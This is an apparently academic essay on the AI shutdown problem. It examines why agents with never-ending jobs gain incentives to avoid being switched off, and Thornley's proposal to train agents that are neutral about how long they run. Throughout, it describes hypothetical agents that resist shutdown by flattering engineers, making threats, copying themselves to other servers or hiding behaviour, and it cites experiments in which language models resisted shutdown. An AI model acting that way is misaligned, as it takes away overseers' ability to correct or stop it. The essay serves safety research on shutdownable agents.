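# Trajectory-length neutrality for AI agents with indefinite responsibilities

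## What is an indefinite responsibility, and why does it give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown?

An artificial agent is a piece of software or a robot that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. An *indefinite responsibility* is a job that is never finished and yields value for as long as the agent does it, such as keeping a town supplied with water. Booking a flight, by contrast, is over once the flight is booked. Indefinite responsibilities matter for AI safety because they give an agent something to lose whenever it is turned off. People need to be able to turn an agent off, if only because it may have learned the wrong goal.

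Researchers call the general difficulty the *shutdown problem*. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) describes it as the problem of designing an agent that (1) shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and (3) otherwise pursues its goals competently. The button stands for any channel through which people can stop the agent. An agent could try to prevent its use by making threats or promises, copying itself to other servers, or hiding behaviour that would make its overseers want to press it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites experiments in which some language models resist shutdown when a task is incomplete. The third condition makes the problem hard. An agent that did nothing would satisfy the first two but be useless, and Thornley worries that developers would then choose to build agents that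 satisfy only the third.

### The caretaker

Thornley's framework divides time into *timesteps*. At each timestep, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The agent's *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions up to shutdown, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. A run in which the shutdown signal never comes counts as an additional possible length.

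Suppose a caretaker agent keeps a town's pumping station working. Each timestep is a day, and a good day, when the pumps run properly, is worth 1. The town's engineers may press the shutdown button at the end of any day, after that day's work has counted, and the agent earns nothing from then on. The *hazard* is the chance that they press it on a given day if the agent is still running. None of the papers discussed below uses this example, and the calculations with it follow from the definitions alone.

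Suppose the daily hazard is 0.01, and the agent could reduce it to 0.005, say by flattering the engineer on duty. How much the agent gains from this depends on its job. If it has five days to map the town's pipes, and must still be running after the fifth evening to hand over the map, its chance of finishing is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%. The lower hazard raises this to 0.995⁵, or about 97.5%. For the caretaker, the expected number of good days at a constant hazard *h* is 1 + (1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² + …, which sums to 1/*h*, so halving the hazard doubles its expected good days from 100 to 200. Even if the map is worth as much as five good days, the mapping agent gains only about 0.12 of a good day from the lower hazard, compared with 100 for the caretaker.

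An agent whose job has an end can also have a reason to avoid shutdown. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which Thornley quotes, is about a job that takes a few minutes. Thornley's First Theorem covers cases in which interfering with the shutdown button changes only the chance that it is pressed. Under six conditions on the agent's preferences and foresight, any preference for the button to stay unpressed is then enough to make the agent reliably try to prevent a press. The mapping agent has such a preference too. An endless job changes how much the agent is willing to give up to avoid shutdown. This matters in practice because resisting shutdown usually takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could have used for its work.

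The example also assumes that the agent counts only the good days in its own trajectory. An agent that counted all the town's good days, whoever ran the pumps, would lose nothing by handing over to an equally good successor. But it would still have a reason to resist whenever it thought the successor was worse than itself.

### Scoring a stream of value that does not end

The figures of 100 and 200 come from the *total* score, which gives one point for each good day. An endless run of good days scores infinity, but so does an endless run in which the pumps fail every other day, so the total cannot rank the two. This problem does not arise as long as the hazard stays above some fixed positive level, because the expected total is then finite.

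The *discounted* score multiplies each day's value by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every day of delay. With γ = 0.99, an endless run of good days scores 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100, and a run that stops after a hundred days scores about 63. Discounting gives every stream a finite score, but it makes the distant future count for almost nothing. If the caretaker also faces a constant hazard *h*, its expected score is 1/(1 − γ(1 − *h*)).

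The *long-run average* takes the total over the first *n* days, divides it by *n*, and lets *n* grow without limit. An endless run with one good day in ten scores 0.1. A million good days followed by shutdown score 0, because the zeros after shutdown eventually swamp them. An average-maximising caretaker would thus take the endless run of mostly broken pumps over the million perfect days. Oddly, it would not bother to halve a constant hazard, since shutdown comes sooner or later at either level and the score is 0 both times. Its only reason to interfere is to raise the chance that shutdown *never* comes. (One could average over just the days the agent ran. A single good day would then score as well as a thousand, and the agent would have a reason to stop before old pumps began to fail.)

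| Job and score | Hazard 0.01 | Hazard 0.005 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day map, worth 5 if finished | 4.75 | 4.88 | 0.12 |
| Caretaker, total | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Caretaker, discounted, γ = 0.99 | 50.3 | 66.9 | 16.6 |
| Caretaker, discounted, γ = 0.9 | 9.17 | 9.57 | 0.40 |
| Caretaker, long-run average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two discounted rows suggest making the agent impatient, so that it hardly cares about the hazard. Thornley thinks this approach looks promising but warns that less patient agents are generally less useful. His Third Theorem concerns agents with complete preferences, meaning roughly that for any two options they either prefer one or are exactly indifferent. Given this and a few other conditions, an agent patient enough to give up some value now for more value later will in some cases also give up value now to prevent or cause a later press of the button. The more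 patient the agent, the more it will give up. In his example, an agent whose goal is to discover facts would rather discover 101 facts at the second timestep than 50 at the first. If it is also indifferent between shutting down at once and idling for one timestep first, it will forgo the 50 facts to delay shutdown and discover the 101. He leaves open whether people can ensure that interfering with the button always requires an agent to give up more value than it is willing to lose.

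Patience is also a large part of being a good caretaker. At γ = 0.9, an agent values the entire future after the next thirty days at about 0.42 of a good day now. It would therefore not give up one good day for an overhaul that saved the pumps from permanent failure next month. A town would not want this agent looking after its water supply, even if the agent did not resist shutdown.

This reasoning assumes that running is worth more to the agent than being off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model, by Martin and coauthors, in which every reward is negative except for a zero at shutdown, so the optimal agent shuts down as soon as it can. A caretaker that scored −1 for each day of failure and 0 for everything else would be close to that case, because it could never score higher by running than by being off.

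### How general is the link between patience and avoiding shutdown?

The caretaker's particular reward happens to favour staying on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what holds across rewards in general. It uses Markov decision processes, models with a finite set of states in which each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities and each state carries a reward. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave and whose reward it collects from then on. For an agent that maximises average reward, only where it ends up matters, because the rewards it earns along the way don't affect the long-run average.

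Turner and colleagues then count how many assignments of rewards make shutdown the best outcome. Suppose the caretaker can settle permanently into one of three conditions: off, running the old pump, or running the new one. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these conditions in six ways. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the best policy avoids shutdown. With more ways of staying on, the share of assignments that favour shutdown falls further. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for any starting assignment of rewards, and conclude that average-maximising agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

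Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. The theorems also count every reshuffling of the rewards equally, although designers try to choose good rewards and some reshufflings are likelier than others. The shutdown result applies to the limiting case of no discounting. For a discount factor γ slightly below 1, Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, and they leave the connection between the two cases to future work.

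In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider agents whose goals come from training. Many different reward functions would produce the same behaviour in the situations an agent met during training, and they assume that the agent learns one of these *training-compatible* goals at random. They then consider a new situation where one action leads to shutdown and no reward is negative. In their model, the agent receives reward only once for the shutdown state, but it receives reward every time it visits a *recurrent* state, one it can keep returning to. The discounted number of these visits grows without bound as γ approaches 1.

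Once that number exceeds 1, any goal that favours shutdown can be turned into one that favours avoiding it by swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and the recurrent state. The new goal fits the training equally well, because neither state appeared there. If there are *n* recurrent states of this kind, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least nine goals in ten.

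An indefinite responsibility has many recurrent states, and the agent's patience determines how many of them count toward *n*. Suppose the caretaker reaches the state "monthly inspection passed" on the thirtieth day and every thirty days after that. The state's discounted visit count is about 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and about 2.9 at γ = 0.99, so it adds to *n* only for the more patient agent.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad (2026) objects to the assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. A person who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, because they have learned about theft from other cases. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems also learn features that carry over to new situations, so an agent with experience of honouring shutdown requests may well honour one in an unfamiliar situation. He grants that present training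 may contain too little of that experience, but this would be a different argument from Krakovna and Kramar's.

The objection seems right. The theorem also requires that the agent cannot reach any state from its training once it is in the new situation, but a caretaker that avoids shutdown will normally go straight back to the pumps it trained on. The theorem therefore applies less directly to an endless routine than the routine's many recurrent states would suggest.

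A similar objection applies to Turner and colleagues' counting argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same style of theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Redescribing shutdown as many states instead of one is unlikely to make real agents easier to shut down, so the count is probably weak evidence about how they would behave.

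The caretaker has a reason to avoid shutdown because its reward gives credit for every good day, with little or no discounting. Designers might well choose such a reward on purpose, and the reason it creates does not depend on counting goals. A trained agent may have other aims, including respect for the people who want to turn it off, and these theorems do not show that such aims would be outweighed. But they would compete with a large and growing incentive to avoid shutdown. Halving the hazard from 0.01 gains the caretaker 100 expected good days, and halving it again gains another 200.

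Making the agent impatient would weaken its reason to avoid shutdown, but it would also make the agent worse at its work. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) instead proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition abbreviated as POST. This is an odd requirement for an agent with an indefinite responsibility, because a longer trajectory contains more of what the agent is there to provide. It raises the question of whether an agent can care about every day of its work without caring how many days there are.

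## How is neutrality about trajectory length supposed to remove that reason?

Valuing long and short runs equally, the obvious way to stop an agent from caring how long it runs, works only if conditions are exactly as the designers expected. Thornley regards this as balancing the agent on a knife edge. Suppose the designers adjust the caretaker's score so that shutdown tonight and shutdown in a month score the same. If the pumps then run slightly better than expected, the longer run scores higher and the caretaker has a reason to avoid shutdown, while if they run slightly worse, it has a reason to cause shutdown.

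More careful tuning would not help, as three options show. In *Short*, the caretaker runs for ten days, all of them good. In *Long*, it runs for twenty days, ten of them good. *Long+* also lasts twenty days, but eleven are good. A useful caretaker prefers Long+ to Long. If its preferences are complete and it is indifferent between Short and Long, it must prefer Long+ to Short, because improving one of two equally good options makes it better than the other. If it is instead indifferent between Short and Long+, it must prefer Short to Long. Either way, it has a preference between two options of different lengths.

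The POST-Agents Proposal avoids this by giving up completeness. The agent has no preference between Short and Long or between Short and Long+, but it prefers Long+ to Long. Thornley calls a lack of preference a *preferential gap* when it can remain after one of the options is improved. People seem to have such gaps too. Someone torn between two careers will often still be torn after one employer adds a hundred dollars to the salary.

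"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but not between any two trajectories of different lengths. Without the same-length preferences, it would do everything at random and be useless. *Towards shutdownable agents* describes training this pattern with DReST, a reward that falls when the agent repeats a trajectory length.

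### From trajectories to lotteries

A deployed agent usually chooses an action rather than a trajectory, and the action gives it some chance of each of many trajectories. Decision theorists call this probability distribution a *lottery*. Two lotteries are *same-length* if they give positive probability to exactly the same set of trajectory lengths. For example, a 60% chance of running for one timestep and a 40% chance of running for two is same-length with a 90% chance of one and a 10% chance of two. It is not same-length with the certainty of running for one timestep, because that lottery gives no chance of running for two.

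Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between same-length lotteries. Developers could train for this directly, but he also derives it from POST and three conditions that he expects competent agents to satisfy by default. Under one of these conditions, *Negative Dominance*, an agent that prefers lottery X to lottery Y must also prefer some possible trajectory of X to some possible trajectory of Y. Given POST, this rules out any preference between lotteries that have no length in common.

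Partly overlapping lotteries are harder. Suppose an agent makes money for its user and cares only about the user's bank balance. Lottery A gives $3 and one timestep for certain. Lottery B gives $2 and one timestep in two cases out of three, and $5 and two timesteps in the remaining case. A's trajectory is better in two cases out of three and the agent never prefers B's, so one might expect it to prefer A. Thornley's *Non-Arbitrariness* condition requires roughly that if an agent has any preferences between partly overlapping lotteries, it has them in clear cases of this kind. *Acyclicity* forbids preferences that go round in a circle. He then constructs six lotteries over three equally likely states of the world:

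| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 |
| B | $2, length 1 | $2, length 1 | $5, length 2 |
| C | $1, length 1 | $4, length 2 | $4, length 2 |
| D | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 |
| E | $5, length 1 | $2, length 2 | $2, length 2 |
| F | $4, length 1 | $4, length 1 | $1, length 2 |

Each lottery gives a better trajectory of the same length than the one below it in two of the states. In the other state the lengths differ, so the agent has no preference. But F stands in exactly this relation to A. An agent that preferred A to B on these grounds would therefore also prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A. Acyclicity rules this out, so the agent can have no preferences between partly overlapping lotteries at all. (If a two-in-three chance doesn't seem clear enough, the same construction works with more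 states and a higher chance.)

This result would be disastrous if resisting and allowing shutdown led to different sets of lengths, because the agent would have no preference between them and would sometimes resist. Thornley replies that competent agents in deployment always face same-length lotteries. Suppose an agent takes an action that it believes leaves no chance of running for exactly *n* timesteps. If it updates its probabilities by conditioning on evidence, no later observation can raise that probability above zero. It would also accept a bet in which it loses everything if it runs for *n* timesteps and gains nothing otherwise. A competent agent would avoid this position, so it gives every length some probability whatever it does. Resisting might give it a 1% chance of shutdown at the first timestep and a 99% chance at the second, and allowing shutdown might reverse these figures,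 but the two lotteries are still same-length.

The argument describes an ideally careful agent. A real one might round a tiny chance down to zero, for instance by assuming that cutting a cable makes shutdown tonight impossible. The trajectory lengths it considers possible if it cuts the cable would then only partly overlap with those it considers possible if it doesn't, so it would have no preference between the two options and would sometimes cut the cable.

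### Why a neutral agent doesn't pay for more time

The agent may have preferences between resisting and allowing shutdown, but nothing so far determines which it prefers. The next step uses a principle called *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts*. Thornley introduces it with an ice cream shop where a wheel spin decides which free flavour a customer gets. The customer has no preference between the flavours. The server offers, for a dollar, to bias the wheel towards a flavour of her choice, though he can't rule any flavour out. She should refuse, because she would be paying to change the probabilities of outcomes she has no preference between.

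Let X be a lottery over options X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, between which the agent has no preference, and let Y be a lottery over Y₁, Y₂, …, Yₙ. Suppose the agent finds each Xᵢ at least as good as the matching Yᵢ and prefers at least one Xᵢ to its matching Yᵢ. The agent then prefers X to Y, as long as every option in both lotteries has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. This holds however the probabilities differ between X and Y.

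Thornley gives two reasons to expect this of competent agents. Imagine a customer who can choose her flavour on Mondays but spins the wheel anyway, and who bribes the server on Tuesdays, when she has to spin. Spinning on Mondays makes sense if she doesn't care about the flavour, but then it is strange that she pays on Tuesdays. He also thinks that ordinary training discourages such payments. A coffee-fetching agent may choose at random between two identical cups, because its user doesn't mind which one it brings. But the user will mind if the agent spends their money bribing the barista to hand over the right-hand cup, and training will correct this.

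The argument from training applies poorly to trajectory lengths. The coffee agent chooses at random because its user has no preference, whereas a POST-agent chooses at random between lengths because developers trained it to, and a town may care a great deal whether its caretaker runs for a week or a year. The case for the principle therefore rests mainly on how odd it is to give something up to influence what one is otherwise content to leave to chance.

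Together with preferences only between same-length lotteries, the principle implies *Neutrality*: the agent never accepts a loss to shift probability between trajectory lengths. More exactly, if X and Y are same-length lotteries, and the agent finds X at least as good as Y at every length with positive probability and prefers X at one or more of them, it always chooses X. To prove this, Thornley splits each lottery into what it gives at the shortest possible length, at the next shortest, and so on. The agent has no preference between these pieces of X, because they differ in length, so the principle applies. In earlier work he called a similar condition *Timestep Dominance*. He also reports an unpublished derivation by Sami Petersen, which reaches Neutrality from POST by a different dominance principle.

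POST is the only condition used so far that developers must train for specifically, although they can also train for its extension to lotteries. Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy the other conditions.

He illustrates Neutrality with an agent that has learned the wrong goal and cares only about making paperclips. People want to shut it down. If it allows this, it makes one paperclip at the first timestep and two more in the unlikely case that it runs for a second. If it resists, it doesn't make the first paperclip but is much more likely to reach the second timestep.

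| Option | Paperclips if it runs for one timestep | Paperclips if it runs for two | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist. But Allow yields one more paperclip at each length, so a neutral agent always chooses Allow. The same holds for the caretaker that can halve its daily hazard by flattering an engineer. Suppose the flattery takes time away from the pumps and removes a tenth of the first good day. It still raises the expected number of good days from 100 to 199.9. But a thirty-day run with flattery contains 29.9 good days instead of 30, a year's run contains 364.9 instead of 365, and runs of every other length also lose a tenth of a day, so a neutral caretaker does not flatter the engineer.

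To extend this to situations with many options, Thornley assumes *Maximality*, which says that the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and chooses at random among the rest. He then defines a condition called *Resisting Shutdown is Costly* (ReSIC), which holds if, for every way of resisting, there is a same-length way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good for the agent at each trajectory length and better at some. Where ReSIC holds, a neutral agent never resists, because it always prefers some way of allowing shutdown. Thornley thinks ReSIC holds in almost all situations, since resisting uses up resources.

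### Is this a mistake in reasoning?

Comparing Allow and Resist one length at a time looks suspicious, because the agent's choice affects how long the trajectory is. Thornley considers a case from the philosopher James Joyce in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car while you are away. Whether you come back to an intact windshield or a smashed one, you will wish you had kept the money. That doesn't mean you should refuse, because paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely.

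He answers that this case depends on a preference that POST-agents don't have. You would rather pay $10 and have an intact windshield than keep the money and have a smashed one, so it makes sense to pay for better odds. The paperclip agent would similarly need to prefer making no paperclips at first and two later to making one and then shutting down. Those trajectories have different lengths, so it has no preference between them and no reason to give anything up for better odds of the longer one.

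Thorstad makes the charge again using the example of a tax dodger. The tax dodger reasons that the authorities will either jail him for not paying or they won't, and that in both cases he will be better off if he kept the money, so he shouldn't pay. Thorstad argues that an agent trained to be neutral reasons similarly. Thornley's answer seems to work here too. The tax dodger would rather be free and poorer than in jail and richer, but an agent that satisfied POST would have no such preference between trajectory lengths, so its reasoning contains no error given what it wants.

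Thorstad's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the user often prefers a longer run even if the agent doesn't. He describes a small grid world where an agent collects coins and can press a button to extend its run from two timesteps to five. A neutral agent chooses at random between the two lengths, however many more coins the longer run would bring. The loss can be arbitrarily large, and he counts it as a *safety tax*, a sacrifice of performance for safety.

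He is right that POST has this drawback. How much it would affect a town depends on who controls the length of the run. If the engineers alone decide when to stop the caretaker, they can have a longer run by not pressing the button, so they lose little from the caretaker's indifference to how long it runs. They lose more if the caretaker can do something useful to keep itself in service, because it has no reason to do it.

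### Neutrality+: trading one length against another

Neutrality settles a choice only if one option is at least as good as the other at every length, which is rarely true in long-term work. In another of Thornley's examples, the money-making agent can *Exploit*, which earns $1 at the first timestep and nothing at the second, or *Invest*, which earns nothing at first and $3 at the second. Exploit is better by $1 if the agent stops after one timestep, and Invest is better by $2 if it stops after two. The caretaker faces the same kind of choice whenever an overhaul would sacrifice a good day now to save several later.

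To settle such choices, he derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*. He first assumes that the agent's preferences between lotteries of any single length *i* satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory. This makes it possible to represent them with a utility function uᵢ. Write Xᵢ for what lottery X gives if the trajectory has length *i*. The agent then always chooses X over a same-length lottery Y if

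Σᵢ uᵢ(Xᵢ) > Σᵢ uᵢ(Yᵢ),

where the sums run over the lengths that have positive probability. An ordinary maximiser of expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length given its choice. A neutral+ agent leaves the probabilities out. If a dollar counts the same at both lengths, Exploit scores 1 + 1 = 2 and Invest scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

These sums make sense only if the utilities at different lengths are in the same units, and the axioms do not ensure this. Each function uᵢ comes with its own arbitrary scale, as temperatures do in Celsius and Fahrenheit. To fix the scales relative to each other, Thornley uses a condition he calls the *Ramsey Yardstick*, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. For lotteries of lengths *l* and *m*, it requires that

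uₗ(Xₗ) − uₗ(Yₗ) = uₘ(Xₘ) − uₘ(Yₘ)

exactly when the agent is indifferent between an even chance of Xₗ or Yₘ and an even chance of Yₗ or Xₘ. Moving from Y to X is then worth the same at either length.

Suppose developers want a dollar to count equally in one-timestep and two-timestep runs. They offer the agent a choice between two lotteries, each with an even chance of either length. *Early* pays a dollar only if the run is short, and *Late* pays a dollar only if the run is long. They first train the agent to choose between these at random. Random choice could reflect a preferential gap rather than indifference, so they also train the agent to choose Early every time its payout rises to two dollars, and to respond in the same way to other improvements and losses in either lottery. Thornley proves that one such pair of lotteries fixes the exchange rate between the two lengths for all others.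 The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive, and that an agent indifferent between two lotteries with the same probabilities of each length stays indifferent when it has some chance of getting a third lottery instead of either.

Developers can choose the exchange rate. If they train the agent to treat an extra dollar at length *l* like an extra fifty cents at length *m*, it will act as though *l* were half as likely as *m*. The scale of utility at one length relative to the others is that length's *length weight*. If two-timestep runs have weight *w* and one-timestep runs have weight 1, Exploit scores 1 + *w* and Invest scores 3*w*, so the agent invests only if *w* is above one half. The real chance of reaching the second timestep doesn't affect its choice. That chance is 99% in Thornley's example, but the agent would choose the same way at 1%.

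A neutral+ agent therefore behaves like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect the chances of running for any given length, though it doesn't have to believe this. The caretaker can know how flattery would affect the engineer's decision and still have no reason to use it. Thornley sees this as an advantage over making an agent falsely believe that shutdown is impossible, since that agent might discover the truth or distort its other beliefs to fit.

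His proof of Neutrality+ rearranges utility between lengths until Neutrality applies. With equal length weights, Invest scores 0 at the short length and 3 at the long one, written (0, 3), and Exploit scores (1, 1). The first step is to compare Invest with a slightly worse version of it, (0, 2.5), that has an even chance of each length. The agent prefers Invest to this version by Neutrality. Moving 1.25 units from the long length to the short one, a little at a time, turns the worse version into (1.25, 1.25). The agent is indifferent to each move by the Ramsey Yardstick and the assumption about third lotteries. It prefers (1.25, 1.25) to Exploit, again by Neutrality, because (1.25, 1.25) is better at both lengths. By transitivity, it prefers Invest to Exploit. The same steps work for any pair of lotteries covered by the condition.

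Incomplete preferences seem to expose an agent to *money pumps*, series of trades that each look acceptable but leave it worse off. A caretaker that starts with Long+ might swap it for Short, because it has no preference between them, and then swap Short for Long, which is worse than Long+. Thornley appeals to *resolute choice*, Edward McClennen's idea that an agent can adopt a plan at the outset and stick to it. The caretaker could then refuse to end up with anything worse than an option it has already given up. But after giving up Long+, it must always keep Short when someone offers it Long, so its choice between those lengths is no longer random. The problem should be less serious in deployment, where on Thornley's account the agent always chooses between same-length lotteries, because Neutrality+ makes its preferences between those complete. But neutral agents also violate *Independence*,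 the requirement that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed with the same third lottery, and this violation can expose them to money pumps too. Thornley acknowledges that the threat of these losses could lead an agent to change its preferences and begin resisting shutdown. He expects such changes to be difficult and resource-intensive, and thinks a neutral agent would make them in whichever way used the fewest resources, which people would probably notice.

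Neutrality+ also covers only lotteries that give positive probability to the same *finite* set of lengths, a restriction that matters more for an indefinite responsibility. If the set is infinite, both sums can be infinite, and comparing them then doesn't determine which lottery to prefer. Thornley suggests in a footnote that choosing the relative scales carefully can deal with such cases. The caretaker might run for any number of days, so whether Neutrality+ can guide its choices at all depends on how developers set those scales.

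## Can a neutral agent compare its options when its duty has no last day?

If the pumps run well every day and all lengths have equal weight, a neutral+ caretaker adds 1 for a one-day run, 2 for a two-day run, 3 for a three-day run, and so on. Because there is no longest run, the total score is infinite. It would also be infinite if the pumps failed every other day.

Thornley writes that lotteries over infinitely many lengths "can be accommodated by fixing the relative scales" of the utility functions carefully, and *Towards shutdownable agents* repeats the remark. He doesn't say which scales would work or show that his proof of Neutrality+ still holds for these lotteries. The calculations below apply his definitions to the infinite case, and he makes only the claims explicitly attributed to him.

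### How length weights become a survival curve

Suppose for now that the value of each day depends only on what the caretaker does, and not on when the engineers eventually shut it down. Write *r*(*t*) for the value of day *t*, and *w*(*l*) for the length weight of runs that last *l* days. A run of *l* days then contributes *w*(*l*) × (*r*(1) + … + *r*(*l*)) to the score. Day 3 appears in the contribution of every run that lasts at least three days, and in no other. Grouping the terms by day instead of by length gives

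score = *W*(1)*r*(1) + *W*(2)*r*(2) + *W*(3)*r*(3) + …,

where *W*(*t*) = *w*(*t*) + *w*(*t* + 1) + … is the total weight of all the runs long enough to include day *t*.

Suppose only three lengths are possible, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then *W*(1) = 1, *W*(2) = 0.5 and *W*(3) = 0.2. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would multiply the three days' utilities by the same numbers if it thought it had a 50% chance of reaching day 2 and a 20% chance of reaching day 3. *W* is therefore an *as-if survival curve*, meaning the survival probabilities that the caretaker acts on, whatever the true ones are. The weights needn't add up to 1, because only their ratios affect the caretaker's choices. Dividing *W* by *W*(1) turns it into probabilities, as long as *W*(1) is finite.

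The developers fix this curve, and flattering an engineer doesn't change it. They can also choose the curve first and derive the weights from it, since *w*(*l*) = *W*(*l*) − *W*(*l* + 1). They can then set those weights using the Ramsey Yardstick, Thornley's method for fixing exchange rates between lengths.

### Which weights give usable scores?

Weighting all run lengths equally, which seems the natural choice for a neutral agent, favours the early days because more runs include them. If the longest run is *N* days and every length has weight 1, then day *t* has total weight *W*(*t*) = *N* − *t* + 1. With *N* = 1,000, the first day counts 1,000 times, day 500 counts 501 times, and the last day counts once.

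The cap also creates a problem for a caretaker that outlasts it. Days after the cap have no weight, so on day 1,001 the caretaker would have no reason to prefer working pumps to broken ones. If developers put the cap a thousand years away, the curve would be almost flat for the first few decades, and the caretaker would act as though it were nearly certain to keep running during that time.

If developers remove the cap and keep the weights equal, every *W*(*t*) is infinite. The caretaker can still compare some options by looking at the difference between them at each length. Suppose it can give up 1 today for 1.01 a million days later. It loses 1 at each of the million shortest lengths and gains 0.01 at every longer one. If it adds these differences in order, starting from the shortest length, the total becomes positive at about 101 million days and then grows without limit. The caretaker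 would therefore make this trade, and any similar trade with a net gain, however small or distant.

Now suppose the caretaker can reinvest the return on the same terms each time it comes due. Any plan to collect the return is then worse than a plan to reinvest once more and collect later. Never collecting is worse than all of these plans, because the caretaker invests and gets nothing back. Maximality forbids choosing an option when a preferred one is available, so it rules out every plan the caretaker has.

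Another idea is to judge each run against the best possible run of the same length. *Towards shutdownable agents* measures usefulness as the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length of its run. For the caretaker, a run of *l* days would get the weight 1/*l*, so that a perfect run scores 1 however long it is. But the sum of these scores over all possible run lengths is still infinite. A cap of 1,000 days makes the sum finite, but later days count for much less. Day 500 counts about 9% as much as day 1, compared with about 50% when all run lengths have equal weight.

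It isn't enough for the weights to add up to a finite number, either. Suppose runs of *l* days have weight 1/(*l*(*l* + 1)), giving 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These weights add up to 1, and the as-if survival curve is *W*(*t*) = 1/*t*, so the caretaker acts as though it had a one in 200 chance of reaching day 200. But an endless supply of good days scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

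A caretaker with this curve would behave strangely. It would refuse to give up one good day now for the equivalent of three good days on day 201, because it values them at only 3/201, or about 0.015, of a good day now. Yet it would accept any finite one-off loss for a permanent 1% improvement in the pumps, because 1% of an infinite sum is still infinite. If the loss were one good day, the improvement would take about 4 × 10⁴³ days to make up for it by the curve's weights.

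*Geometric* weights avoid these problems. If *w*(*l*) = (1 − γ)γ^(*l*−1), then *W*(*t*) = γ^(*t*−1), which is ordinary discounting with a factor of γ. At γ = 0.99, the caretaker acts as though the hazard were always 0.01, and an endless run of good days scores 100. Halving the true hazard would leave that score unchanged.

The table compares these weights, taking a good day today as the unit. The last column shows what the caretaker would give up today for a gain of 3 on day 201.

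| Length weights | Good days on every day that counts | Gain of 3 on day 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, up to 1,000 days | 500.5 | 2.40 |
| Equal, no cap | infinite | 3.00 |
| 1/*l*, up to 1,000 days | 134 | 0.64 |
| 1/(*l*(*l* + 1)), no cap | infinite | 0.015 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 1,000 | 2.46 |

Geometric weights are also convenient because the caretaker's choices don't depend on how long it has been running. On the curve 1/*t*, a gain of 3 that arrives 200 days later is worth 0.015 of a good day on day 1, but 2.5 good days on day 1,000, because 1,000/1,200 is about 0.83. With equal weights and a cap of 1,000 days, the value falls over time instead, and from day 801 onwards a gain that arrives 200 days later is worth nothing.

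### The condition for a finite score

If the value of a day can't exceed some fixed limit, the score is finite whenever *W*(1) + *W*(2) + … is finite. This sum equals 1 × *w*(1) + 2 × *w*(2) + 3 × *w*(3) + …, because *w*(*l*) is counted in each of *W*(1) through *W*(*l*). When the weights add to 1, the sum is the caretaker's expected lifetime under its as-if probabilities, so the condition is that this expected lifetime is finite. The weights 1/(*l*(*l* + 1)) don't meet this condition, even though they give an endless run probability zero.

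If the value of each day grows, the weights must fall faster to keep the score finite. Suppose the caretaker can make each day worth 1 + *g* times the one before, perhaps because the town is growing. With geometric weights, the score is finite only if γ(1 + *g*) is below 1. This allows growth of just over 1% a day at γ = 0.99, and about 0.1% a day, or 44% a year, at γ = 0.999. A pumping station is unlikely to come near either limit, but an agent that reinvests its earnings might briefly exceed 44% a year. The score would still be finite, since it becomes infinite only if such growth continues indefinitely.

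No set of positive weights on all the finite lengths gives every possible stream of value a finite score. For any such weights, a stream in which day *t* is worth 1/*W*(*t*) adds 1 to the score every day, so its total score is infinite. Developers therefore have to choose the weights with some idea of what the agent could achieve, or cap the utility it can get from one day.

According to *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, an earlier paper on the same training method, a discount factor can make an agent prefer to finish its tasks sooner. However, discounting within each run doesn't remove the need for weights between lengths. With a factor of 0.99 inside each run, a very long run of good days scores about 100, but if all lengths have equal weight, the caretaker still adds up infinitely many of these scores.

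When developers use discounting and geometric weights together, the two factors multiply. If each factor is 0.99, a good day on day 201 counts 0.018 times as much as a good day today, compared with 0.134 times if developers use only one factor. A developer who chose each factor separately could easily get a much less patient agent than intended.

### Does the proof of Neutrality+ still work?

Even if a score is finite, the agent might not act on it. Thornley derives Neutrality+ from other conditions, and his derivation assumes that there are finitely many trajectory lengths.

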